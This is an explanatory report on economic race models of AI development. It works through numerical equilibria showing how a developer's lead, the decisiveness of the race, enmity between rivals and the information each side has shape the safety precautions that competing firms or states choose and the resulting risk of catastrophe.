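# Race models of AI development: how the size of a lead affects investment in safety

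## What race models are and what they ask about a lead

A race model is a mathematical model of rivals who compete to reach a technology first and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The rivals may be companies or states, and the technology is advanced AI or something similarly powerful and dangerous. Researchers use these models to work out how many precautions each rival would take if it acted only in its own interest, and how likely the race is to end in catastrophe. This report covers how those choices depend on the lead, written Δ, which is the distance in capability or time between the developer in front (the leader) and the next one. A developer behind the leader is a laggard, and developers with equal or nearly equal capability are level rivals.

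The size of a lead matters to the debate over whether to slow AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development at the frontier so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out one obstacle, which is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down. How much a firm should worry about this presumably depends on how far behind the rival is.

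Economists built the first race models to study patents. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, trace them to Loury's 1979 work on how fast firms do research when they compete for a new technology. Between 1983 and 1987, Fudenberg and co-authors, and then Harris and Vickers, added firms that watch each other's progress, so that a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader or become discouraged. Aghion and colleagues brought step-by-step innovation into growth theory in 2001. Patent race models don't include a risk of catastrophe, and the usual loss is the money that losing firms spend on research. Researchers in AI governance began adding that risk with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which describes teams that gain speed by skimping on safety.

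### The parts of a race model

Every race model needs players (usually two), a measure of who is ahead, a choice that trades speed for safety, a rule that turns relative position into a chance of winning, a prize, and a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives a compact example. Two states each have a research capability x and choose a safety level s between 0 (no precaution) and 1 (full precaution). Each state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, k = x − s. A state with capability 1.2 that chooses s = 0.7 therefore has the same performance, 0.5, as a state with capability 0.8 that chooses s = 0.3.

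Performance then feeds into a chance of winning:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}}$$

Decisiveness, m, is how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the probability of winning. At m = 0, each competitor has a 50% chance. With a performance gap of 0.5, the better performer wins about 73% of the time at m = 2 and over 99% of the time at m = 10.

As for the prize, a state that wins safely gets 1 and a disaster gives everyone 0. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity: 0 for a state indifferent to who wins, 1 for a state that finds the rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The winner's safety level is also the probability that no disaster follows, so the expected payoff is

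$$U_i = s_i P_i + (1 - e)\, s_j P_j$$

Other papers use the same components with different symbols. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has a "technological uncertainty" σ, which is higher when decisiveness is lower, and a "winner's advantage" W in place of e. Some models have no finish line. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, for example, firms earn continuous profits that rise with their own capability and fall with their rival's.

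### Equilibrium, with two developers and some numbers

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. For example, two level rivals, A and B, each choose once between careful development (s = 0.9) and hasty development (s = 0.6). If they choose alike, each wins with probability 0.5. If only one is hasty, the hasty one wins with probability 0.8. These numbers are illustrative, and A's payoffs follow from the formula above.

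| A's choice | B's choice | A's chance of winning | A's payoff, e = 1 | A's payoff, e = 0.5, shared disaster | A's payoff, e = 0.5, private disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.70 |
| hasty | careful | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| careful | hasty | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| hasty | hasty | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

With full enmity, A does better by being hasty whatever B does. Haste raises A's expected payoff from 0.45 to 0.48 if B is careful, and from 0.18 to 0.30 if B is hasty. B faces the same payoffs, so both hurry. Each then gets 0.30 instead of the 0.45 they would get if both were careful, and the risk of disaster is 40% instead of 10%.

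With half the enmity, the game has two equilibria, one in which both developers take care and one in which both rush. A developer whose rival takes care gets a payoff of 0.675 from taking care and 0.57 from rushing, while one whose rival rushes gets 0.42 from taking care and 0.45 from rushing. The payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium the developers reach, because that depends on what each expects the other to do.

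These results assume a shared disaster, which hurts every developer no matter who caused it. A private disaster, shown in the last column, hurts only the careless developer, so the loser gets 0.5 whatever happens to the winner. Care is then the better choice against either kind of rival, and it is no longer an equilibrium for both developers to rush. When the disaster is shared, a developer that holds back is still in danger from a reckless rival, so it may as well try to win. Wioletta Dziuda, co-author of a model of firms racing to artificial general intelligence, gives nearly the same explanation in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* for why firms might keep racing after the expected value of success has turned negative.

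Whether a disaster harms only the developer that caused it or all participants does not always change the result. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many steps in which a developer that skips precautions risks a setback of its own, and the risk grows with the fraction of steps it takes unsafely. Spreading the setback across all participants did not change the results, probably because the loser has little left for a disaster to destroy, at least when the final prize is much larger than everything else. Similarly, in the table, a loser at e = 1 gets nothing in any case, so shared and private disasters give identical payoffs. The distinction does matter for interpreting laboratory evidence, because *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested human participants under a private risk,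 while most of the recent theory concerns a shared one.

### When the lead can change

The race in the table is a one-shot game. Each developer chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, and the lead is set before they choose. In a dynamic game, developers choose repeatedly, and rushing in one round changes the lead in the next.

Adding one round before the race in the table, with e still equal to 1, shows the difference. If only one developer is hasty in the early round, it enters the final round one step ahead. That step multiplies its odds of winning by nine, while haste multiplies them by four, as before. Solving such a game starts with the final round.

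Suppose one developer is a step ahead in the final round. Against a hasty laggard, a careful leader has nine-to-four odds of winning, or about a 69% chance, which is worth 0.62 with s = 0.9. Matching the laggard's haste would raise that chance to 90%, but with s = 0.6 it would be worth only 0.54. So the leader is careful, while the laggard does better with haste (0.18) than with care (0.09). Entering the final round ahead is therefore worth 0.62, compared with 0.30 for entering level and 0.18 for entering behind.

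In the early round, a developer with a careful rival gets 0.62 by hurrying and 0.30 by being careful. With a hasty rival, it gets 0.30 by hurrying and 0.18 by being careful. Both developers therefore hurry, and they would do so even if each one's early haste carried a 10% chance of ending the race in disaster.

The plan "hasty when level, careful when ahead, hasty when behind" is a Markov perfect equilibrium. Choices depend only on the current state (here the lead and the number of rounds left), and neither developer could gain by changing its plan in any state, including states that play never reaches. The unreached states matter in this example because the value of being ahead makes both developers hurry in the early round, and since both hurry, neither gets ahead.

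Because strategies depend only on the current state, a developer must behave the same way after any two histories that lead to the same state. When the state is just the lead, a developer cannot reward or punish a rival's past conduct unless that conduct affected the current lead. Han and colleagues include a strategy that begins safely and then copies the rival's previous move, which such a model would exclude. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh first study Markov perfect equilibria and then a wider class of equilibria, in which the threat of mutual racing later can keep firms at a slower pace now.

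### What counts as safety investment

Emery-Xu and colleagues treat safety as a level that a state subtracts from its performance. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe), states decide whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they have learned how to reduce its risks. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) also studies the timing of deployment. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a safety threshold advances at a fixed speed that firms cannot change, and their only precaution is to slow down.

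These quantities can move in opposite directions within one firm. Suppose a developer doubles its budget from 100 to 200 and cuts the share for safety from 30% to 20%. Its safety spending still rises from 30 to 40. If it is still building as fast as it can, it is taking no precaution as measured by pace.

A pause in development can have different effects in different models. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from advancing the technology, so the risk ends when development stops. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists and less than two months later, capability that already exceeds the safety threshold stays dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. A year's pause therefore gives full protection for that year in the first model and possibly very little in the second. Because the models differ in this way, it is a mistake to count the papers in which "a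 lead increases safety" against those in which it does not. Disaster risk is the closest thing to a common measure, but comparing it across papers also requires checking who suffers the disaster in each.

### Three hypotheses about a lead

The later sections test three claims: that a comfortable leader cuts corners less, that level rivals cut them most, and that a distant laggard gambles. The payoff formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues helps to show where each comes from. Suppose a developer trims its safety level slightly. It gains some chance of winning, and it adds some risk to the victories it would have had anyway. Dividing the gain by the cost gives

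$$m\,(1 - P_i)\,\bigl[s_i - (1-e)\,s_j\bigr]$$

and trimming pays as long as this exceeds 1. The term in square brackets is how much better it is to win with one's own technology than to let the rival win with its own.

For a leader with a 90% chance of winning, 1 − P is only 0.1. Going faster can add little to that chance, while taking more risk endangers a victory that is already likely. This is an intuitive reason to expect a comfortable leader to be careful, but I think it leaves out a lot. A lead in capability gives little protection against rivals when research outcomes depend mostly on luck. A leader may also want to go faster for reasons unrelated to rivals. In every equilibrium of *Racing to Ruin*, the frontier advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it, because better technology earns more even without rivals.

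Level rivals each have an even chance of winning, so 1 − P is 0.5, which is higher than for the leader but lower than for a laggard. If the bracket were the same for everyone, the developer furthest behind would have the strongest reason to cut safety. Level rivals are still dangerous because both are under pressure at once, so no careful developer is likely to win. In the two-round example, the laggard was exactly as hasty as a level rival, yet disaster risk in the final round was 19% with a one-step lead and 40% without one, because the careful leader usually won. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly find that states cut safety drastically when they discover they are close in capability and compete less when they discover they are far apart.

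This claim can also fail. Evenly matched rivals who would all suffer in a disaster have a common interest in restraint. In the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, tied firms pause together when capability is not too far above the safety threshold, but a firm strictly behind always races. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, provided the competitors are highly adversarial and the laggard is fairly close to the leader.

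A laggard with a 10% chance of winning has 1 − P = 0.9 and few likely wins that lower safety would put at risk, so one might expect it to gamble, but the bracketed term can reverse that. With e = 0.5 and a leader at s = 0.9, a laggard whose own safety level is below 0.45 would prefer the leader to win. A distant laggard may also give up because it has almost no chance of winning, which would count against the hypothesis. Stafford and his co-authors find that a laggard of low capability does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. The laggard that cuts corners is nearer the leader and highly hostile to it, so the hypothesis may be wrong to specify a distant one.

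"Gambles" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a laggard skips safety tests, which raises the risk of disaster, possibly for everyone. It can also mean staking its budget on an untried research idea, which may gain much or nothing and, if it fails, may harm only the laggard.

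## The one-shot race: how much safety a lead buys

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader cuts fewer corners on safety when its lead is larger. If everyone can see who is ahead, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, published the model in October 2013, and the journal *AI & Society* printed a version in 2016. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites it on how the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives.

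### The set-up

In the model, n developers compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. As in the later model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each developer chooses a safety level s once and gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The winner's s is again the probability that no disaster follows. Unlike in that model, the developer with the highest score, c − s, wins for certain.

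Capability and safety trade one for one, so a lead can be measured in the same units as safety. A developer that drops every precaution raises its score by 1. If full precautions would delay a project by a year, a lead of Δ = 0.25 is three months. The highest possible capability, μ, is measured in these units too. When μ = 0.2, the weakest possible developer can beat a fully careful rival of the highest capability by giving up a little over a fifth of its precautions. When μ = 10, skimping on safety makes little difference to who wins.

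### When everyone can see the lead

Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. To win, the laggard has to choose a level below s − Δ. It would go only just below, because any further cut adds risk and wins nothing more. Undercutting the leader is therefore worth almost exactly s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard holds back as long as

$$s(1-e) \ge s - \Delta, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

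If the leader wins, its payoff is s, so it wants as much safety as it can have without losing. It chooses a safety level of Δ/e, because above that level the laggard would undercut it. With more than two developers the calculation is the same, and the leader needs to consider only the second-ranked developer.

With e = 0.5, three leads give these results:

| Lead Δ | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Disaster risk |
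|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |

In the middle row, the laggard gets 0.25 (half of 0.5) if it lets the leader win and just under 0.25 if it undercuts. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the laggard could get just under 0.35 by undercutting, more than the 0.30 it would get by losing. At full enmity (e = 1), the same lead of 0.25 supports a safety level of only 0.25, half the level in the middle row, and the leader needs a lead of 1 before it takes full precautions.

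The laggard's temptation to overtake determines how much safety the leader chooses. A leader would choose full safety if it had no rival or could still win. At the equilibrium, however, even slightly more precaution would let the laggard win. This differs from the intuition that a likely winner is careful because extra speed would add little to its chances. A longer lead helps because the laggard has to give up more safety to overtake, and winning with a less safe AI is worth less to it.

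When rivals are exactly level and there is any enmity between them, the formula gives s = 0 and disaster is certain. If both took the same precautions, each would win half the time, and either could make sure of winning by cutting its safety very slightly. The other would respond the same way, until neither took any precautions. *Superintelligence 28 collaboration*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, disputes the idea that a race drives precautions to the minimum, because a developer that spends nothing on safety is racing to win a worthless world and would often prefer a lower chance of winning a more valuable one. The objection is a good one when a small cut in safety brings a small gain in the chance of winning. But exactly level rivals who can see each other cannot make that compromise, because a developer that adds a little safety is certain to lose. I would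 not take the prediction of certain disaster literally, though, since it depends on the slightest advantage deciding the race.

### The laggard takes less care and never wins

At this equilibrium the laggard's safety level is

$$\frac{\Delta}{e} - \Delta = \frac{\Delta(1-e)}{e}$$

which is lower than the leader's by exactly the lead. The two scores are then equal, and the leader wins the tie. The laggard has to be this close behind for the equilibrium to hold, because if it took more care the leader could safely take more care too. At full enmity, the laggard takes no precautions at all.

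In this model, a laggard that takes no precautions never finishes first, so its recklessness does no direct harm. Its only effect is to lower the leader's safety. The model is little help in judging whether desperate laggards cause disasters, because it assumes that a laggard can't win by gambling.

Armstrong and colleagues give one equilibrium for each lead, but their payoffs allow many whenever e is below 1, which the paper does not mention. Suppose e is again 0.5 and the lead 0.25, but the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the laggard 0.05. If the leader adds any safety, it loses the race and gets 0.025 instead of 0.3. The laggard gets 0.15 by losing and would get less than 0.05 by cutting safety enough to win. Neither gains from a change, so this is also an equilibrium, with a disaster risk of 70% instead of 50%. The same holds for any leader's safety level from Δ up to Δ/e (or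 up to 1, if that is smaller), with the laggard's level lower by Δ. The range stops at Δ because a leader below that level could add safety and still beat a laggard with no precautions. At e = 1 the range shrinks to a single point.

The paper has decent reasons for picking the top of the range. At every lower point, the laggard has chosen a safety level at which it would rather lose than win. In the example, it would get 0.05 from winning and gets 0.15 from losing, so its choice makes sense only if it is sure the leader will not make a mistake. The paper also suggests that developers might reach an equilibrium in practice by each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others. If they start from full safety, this process stops at Δ/e, where they no longer gain by undercutting each other.

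If a race starts with few precautions, neither developer has a reason to add more. The leader would lose the race by doing so, and the laggard would benefit only if it could expect the leader to follow, which a one-shot game does not allow. The equilibrium also determines whether lower enmity helps. At the bottom of the range, the leader's safety is Δ regardless of enmity. With two developers and μ = 2, halving enmity from e = 1 to e = 0.5 reduces the average disaster risk from 42% to 23% if they reach the top of the range, but leaves it at 42% if they reach the bottom.

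### When developers cannot see the lead

The paper solves the same race under two other assumptions about what developers know. In the first, no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. The paper describes this as close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources fairly well but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

Every developer then faces the same problem and chooses the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Trimming safety by a small amount ε raises a developer's chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s − (1 − e)s = es. The added risk costs ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

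$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

again with a maximum of 1. The lead does not appear in this formula, since nobody can react to a lead they can't see.

In the other case, each developer knows its own capability, x, but no one else's. More capable developers end up with higher scores, so a developer with capability x wins with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Balancing the gain from trimming against the cost now gives

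$$e(n-1)\,s(x) = x\,[1 - s'(x)]$$

where s′(x) is how fast safety rises with capability. It matters because stronger rivals also take more care, which squeezes the scores together and lets a small cut overtake more of them. Trying a rule of the form s(x) = kx gives k = 1/(en − e + 1), and so

$$s(x) = \frac{x}{en - e + 1}$$

Under this rule, a developer takes more care the stronger it is, no matter how close its rivals are. A weak developer therefore skimps on safety even when it is ahead of all the others.

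With two developers, full enmity and μ = 2, the risk of disaster rises as the developers know more about their capabilities. If neither knows any capability, including its own, both choose s = 2/2 = 1 and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own capability, s = x/2. The better of two random draws between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. If both know both capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead, Δ, up to a maximum of 1. The lead averages 2/3, but any lead beyond 1 adds no safety, so the leader's safety averages 7/12 and the risk is 5/12.

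Public information can make a race more dangerous, an effect called the curse of too much information. Long leads can't make up for the danger of short ones, because no developer can take more than full precautions. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the Emery-Xu model, found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small advantages nearly decide the race.

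### Capability, enmity and the number of developers

The paper's formulas give the following average disaster risks at μ = 2:

| Developers | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

With five developers at full enmity, ignorance gives little protection. The zeros in the table come partly from setting μ = 2 and using only two developers, so they don't show that secrecy makes races safe.

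Raising μ makes every version of the race safer. When the lead is public, a higher μ makes long leads more common, since the average lead is μ/(n + 1), but it doesn't change how much safety a given lead produces. For two developers at full enmity, the risk of disaster is 67% at μ = 1, 42% at μ = 2 and 10% at μ = 10. If developers know only their own capability, the risk at μ = 10 is about 1%, because a disaster is then likely only if the winner, and therefore every developer, is weak. A public race is dangerous whenever the top two are close. As μ approaches zero, precautions disappear in all three versions. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines μ, and they suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks gains a developer little.

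Lower enmity reduces the risk or leaves it at zero in all three cases, at least in the equilibria the first paper selects. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that higher enmity raises the risk of disaster whenever it has an effect. Enmity can also change whether openness lowers the risk. With two developers, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 42% if each knows both capabilities and 56% if each knows only its own, the reverse of the order in the table. The first paper suggests trust-building, shared technology and joint projects as ways to lower enmity. It also notes a conflict in its advice, because secrecy about capabilities can make trust harder to build.

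Extra developers shorten the typical lead. Going from two to five at μ = 2 halves the average lead from 2/3 to 1/3, which is why the public-information risk at full enmity rises from 42% to 67%. The risk can fall, however, when each developer knows only its own capability and μ is high. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two developers to five lowers it from 3% to 1.3%, because the most capable of five is rarely weak. The paper nevertheless favours encouraging groups to merge. Splitting them up would help only in special conditions, and the new groups would have to forget what they knew about each other.

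### How far the formula depends on its assumptions

In the abstract of the journal version, Armstrong and colleagues make their lessons conditional on the results persisting "in more realistic models and analysis". Several of the assumptions matter a good deal for how much safety a lead provides.

The most consequential assumption is that the higher score wins for certain. Emery and colleagues call this extreme, because a developer with even a negligible advantage in performance can't lose, and in the public case everybody knows it. Real projects may advance through more computing power or through different algorithmic ideas, and nobody can be sure beforehand which will work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* replaces certain victory with a probability and allows each state only two options, a pause with full safety or a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, with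 technological uncertainty of 0.1, and pauses while the laggard races, it keeps a net advantage of 0.05. The 2013 rule would make it the certain winner, but the paper's formulas give it about a 62% chance of winning. The laggard wins the other 38% of the time, so its lower safety level now adds directly to the risk of catastrophe.

The same paper also changes how bad a disaster is. In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's safe victory. If a disaster instead costs everyone an amount C, where a safe win is worth 1, then repeating the laggard's calculation (with victory certain again) gives

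$$s = \frac{\Delta(1 + C)}{e}$$

This formula is not in either paper, but it follows from combining their payoffs. At full enmity, a lead of 0.25 lets the leader choose a safety level of 0.25 when C = 0, 0.5 when C = 1, and full safety when C = 3. Fear of disaster makes the laggard less willing to undercut the leader on safety, so the leader can take more care. Developers who regard AI catastrophe as far worse than losing should therefore take much more care than the 2013 numbers imply, provided their rivals share that view.

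When victory is uncertain, the same fear can affect the two sides differently. In the example with a lead of 0.2, where the loser gets nothing after a safe win, the leader pauses and the laggard races if C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calls this outcome "Subversion" and notes that the earlier model has no equivalent.

The straight-line relation between lead and safety comes from the assumption that every unit of safety costs the same amount of speed. The first precautions may well be cheap and the last ones expensive. If the cost in speed is s² instead of s, the laggard's calculation gives

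$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\Delta}{e(2-e)}}$$

At e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 then produces a safety level of 0.37, compared with 0.2 in the original. A lead of 0.5 produces 0.82 instead of full safety, which now takes a lead of 0.75. The cost curve is only an example, but it suggests that the general claim that longer leads produce more safety is more robust than the claim that safety rises in proportion to the lead. A short lead could be enough for the less demanding precautions, and even a long one might not be enough for the more demanding ones.

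Each developer also moves only once, and chance sets the lead. If developers could build their leads beforehand, they would have the same reason to hurry as in the earlier two-round example, since at e = 0.5 a developer that increases its lead from 0.1 to 0.25 raises its payoff from 0.2 to 0.5. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms instead choose their speed at every date, and in *Safety Not Guaranteed* knowledge grows partly by chance, so a laggard may catch up before anyone deploys. The result s = Δ/e probably best describes the last decision before the finish, when it is too late to change the lead.

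Finally, only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster in this model. Emery and colleagues let the losers' systems do damage too, by making overall safety a weighted sum of the winner's and losers' safety levels. In their model, giving the losers more weight raises the risk for plausible weights, because losers tend to be weaker developers, who take fewer precautions, and because each developer can free-ride on the others' safety efforts. The middle row of the table of leads gives a rough idea of the first effect. The leader's safety there is 0.5 and the laggard's is 0.25, so giving the laggard a weight of one fifth lowers overall safety from 0.5 to 0.45, before either adjusts its behaviour. A losing developer might also go on to build its own AI after the race, a possibility that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* leaves for future work.

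### Sharing the prize

A contract might have an effect similar to lowering enmity between rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the 2013 model with a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under such a clause, developers promise in advance to donate a large share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes.

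Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let d measure how little developers value the donations, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If the race ends safely, the winner gets 1 − τd. The loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) from the part the winner keeps and τ(1 − d) from the donated part. The gap between winning and losing shrinks from e to (1 − τ)e. Dividing that gap by the winner's payoff gives the effective enmity:

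$$e' = e\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}$$

The rest of the model is unchanged, so the leader's safety becomes Δ/e′. A developer that will benefit from the donations no matter who wins has less reason to cut its own safety to beat a careful leader.

The leader may gain from this as well. With a lead of 0.25, e = 0.5 and d = 0.2, safety without a clause is 0.5. A pledge of about 56% of the prize halves the effective enmity to 0.25, which is just enough for full safety. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.89 despite the pledge, because it no longer faces an even chance of disaster. The laggard's rises from 0.25 to 0.67. Bova and colleagues show that a clause that guarantees full safety and leaves the leader no worse off exists whenever d is at most 1/(1 + s), where s is the leader's safety without the clause. With s = 0.5, the limit is 2/3, so the leader would accept a clause even if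 it liked the beneficiaries less than it liked its rival.

Developers could also sign before they know who is ahead. For two developers with μ = 2 and e = 0.5, the average payoff without a clause is about 0.58. Pledging the whole prize removes any reason to race and gives a payoff of 1 − d, so both gain if d is below roughly 0.4. The more dangerous the race would otherwise be, the more they gain from signing. A leader whose lead is already large enough for full safety would lose by signing, because the clause would not make it any safer.

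These gains also depend on the developers reaching the top of the range of equilibria. A clause raises the upper limit from Δ/e to Δ/e′ but leaves the lower limit at Δ, so developers at the bottom could sign without changing their behavior. To get everyone to join, Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only if all competitors have signed. Enforcement is harder, because a company that has just won a race to transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

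## How decisive a small lead is and who knows about it

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the payoffs of the 2013 model but let luck play a part in who wins. Their contest formula, introduced earlier, can be rewritten in terms of the gap in performance, where k is capability minus safety level:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + \exp[-m(k_i - k_j)]}$$

As decisiveness, m, grows without limit, the developer with the better performance wins for certain, and the equilibrium becomes the one in the 2013 model.

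Emery and colleagues suggest that a race to advanced AI would be more decisive if adding computing power to known algorithms is enough to build it than if nobody knows which algorithms will work.

### The same lead in two races

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, both developers take full precautions, and enmity is at its maximum (e = 1). The leader then has a 55% chance of winning if m = 1 and a 95% chance if m = 15.

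The leader does worse in both races if it is the first to cut safety. If it cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 55% to 57% in the first race and from 95% to 99% in the second. But one in ten of its wins then ends in disaster, so its expected payoff falls from 0.55 to 0.52 in the first race and from 0.95 to 0.89 in the second.

At m = 1, the same cut lowers the laggard's payoff from 0.45 to 0.43, so the laggard stays careful. At m = 15, the cut raises its chance of winning from 5% to 18% and more than triples its payoff. Its payoff is highest if it lowers its safety level to about 0.65, which gives it a 90% chance of winning.

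The leader would then get a payoff of about 0.10 by staying fully careful, but 0.63 by cutting its own safety to 0.7. Both sides then make further cuts. In equilibrium the leader's safety level is 0.23 and the laggard's is 0.09, the leader wins 71% of the time, and the risk of disaster is 81%. In the race with m = 1, both developers keep full precautions and there is no risk. So the leader with the apparently secure 95% chance ends up far less careful than the one with 55%, because its rival has so much to gain by undercutting it.

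### Why decisive races are usually more dangerous

When both developers can see the lead, each cuts safety until the earlier ratio of gain to loss, m(1 − Pᵢ)[sᵢ − (1 − e)sⱼ], falls to 1. A developer whose ratio is already below 1 at full safety keeps full precautions. Evenly matched developers both choose s = 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1, so doubling decisiveness (m) halves their safety once they have started to cut it. If m is 1 or less, nobody cuts safety at any lead, because neither of the other two factors can exceed 1.

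Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that this case always has exactly one equilibrium in which neither developer randomises, but unequal rivals have no simple formula. Solving the conditions numerically at full enmity gives these disaster risks:

| Decisiveness m | Level rivals | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.5 | Lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 60% | 58% | 47% | 17% |
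| 15 | 87% | 81% | 60% | 16% |
| No limit (2013 model) | 100% | 80% | 50% | 0% |

Risk mostly rises down each column, but with a lead of 0.5 it climbs to 60% at m = 15 and then drops to 50% in the limit. At m = 15 the laggard wins about one race in seven through luck, and it takes almost no precautions. In the limit it can win only by undercutting the leader, and when the lead is longer, the laggard would have to give up too much safety to do that. A comfortable leader can therefore be safer in a perfectly decisive race than in a fairly decisive one.

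The row for m = 2 is an exception to the idea that level rivals are the most dangerous. Here, level rivals are barely willing to keep full precautions. If one falls behind, it has less to lose by cutting safety, so it cuts precautions while the leader stays careful. The lead therefore creates a small risk that is absent when the rivals are level.

In simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, risk in the public case, averaged over all possible leads, rises steeply with decisiveness (m) and then falls slightly beyond about m = 20. For this case, they prove only that risk is higher when m is unlimited than when it is close to zero.

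The formulas in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* show the same effect. In the earlier example with a lead of 0.2 and m = 10, the laggard joined the leader's pause only if a disaster was more than about 3.6 times as bad as a safe win was good. At m = 5, the threshold falls to about 1.6. Somebody always wins in these formulas, so σ, the paper's equivalent of 1/m, measures uncertainty about who will win, although the paper describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

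There is little historical evidence on decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939–40, scientists' estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. It then raised spending sharply and, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, gave safety a smaller share. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, so enmity had risen along with decisiveness.

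### Three states of knowledge

The model has the same three information conditions as the 2013 one: unknown, private and public. Each developer's capability is again a random value between 0 and μ, and everyone knows that range and the value of m.

In the unknown case, developers don't know even their own capability. Let F(c) be the chance that a developer with capability c beats a randomly chosen rival that takes the same precautions. Both developers then choose

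$$s = \frac{\mu}{2e\,[F(\mu) - F(0)]}$$

up to a maximum of 1. The term in brackets is the difference between the strongest developer's chance of winning and the weakest's. It approaches 1 as the race becomes more decisive, which lowers safety towards the 2013 result.

In the private case, each developer knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's. The published solution, again with a maximum of 1, is

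$$s(x) = \frac{1}{F(x)^e}\int_{-\infty}^{x} F(c)^e\,dc$$

and safety rises with x. The public case, in which both capabilities are known, uses the pair of conditions from the last part. The papers give proofs that risk rises with decisiveness in the unknown and private cases unless it is zero, and that the unknown case is at least as safe as the private one. For the claim that the unknown case is also at least as safe as the public one, Emery and colleagues offer only graphs for a few extreme parameter values.

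### Learning that a rival is near or far

Revealing capabilities has opposite effects depending on how close the rivals are. Rivals who discover they are close cut safety drastically, since a small cut could now decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this to the space race, in which the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 led the United States to speed up a satellite programme it had treated as a low priority. Rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart.

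Whether a distant laggard competes less depends on enmity. At m = 8 and e = 0.5, evenly matched rivals both choose a safety level of 0.5. If one is ahead by 1, the leader takes full precautions and the laggard raises its safety level to 0.63, because it would rather lose to a safe leader than win with a dangerous system. At full enmity, the laggard instead lowers its safety level, from 0.25 when the rivals are even to 0.14 when it is far behind, and only the leader becomes more careful. As real cases of both kinds, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Argentina and Brazil, which were technically able to build nuclear weapons but stayed out of the race, and North Korea, which developed them despite low capability because enmity was high.

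According to the papers, the benefit of learning about large gaps outweighs the harm of learning about small ones unless decisiveness (m) is high. With μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is safer than private until m reaches about 6, above which the 2013 finding that public information is more dangerous holds.

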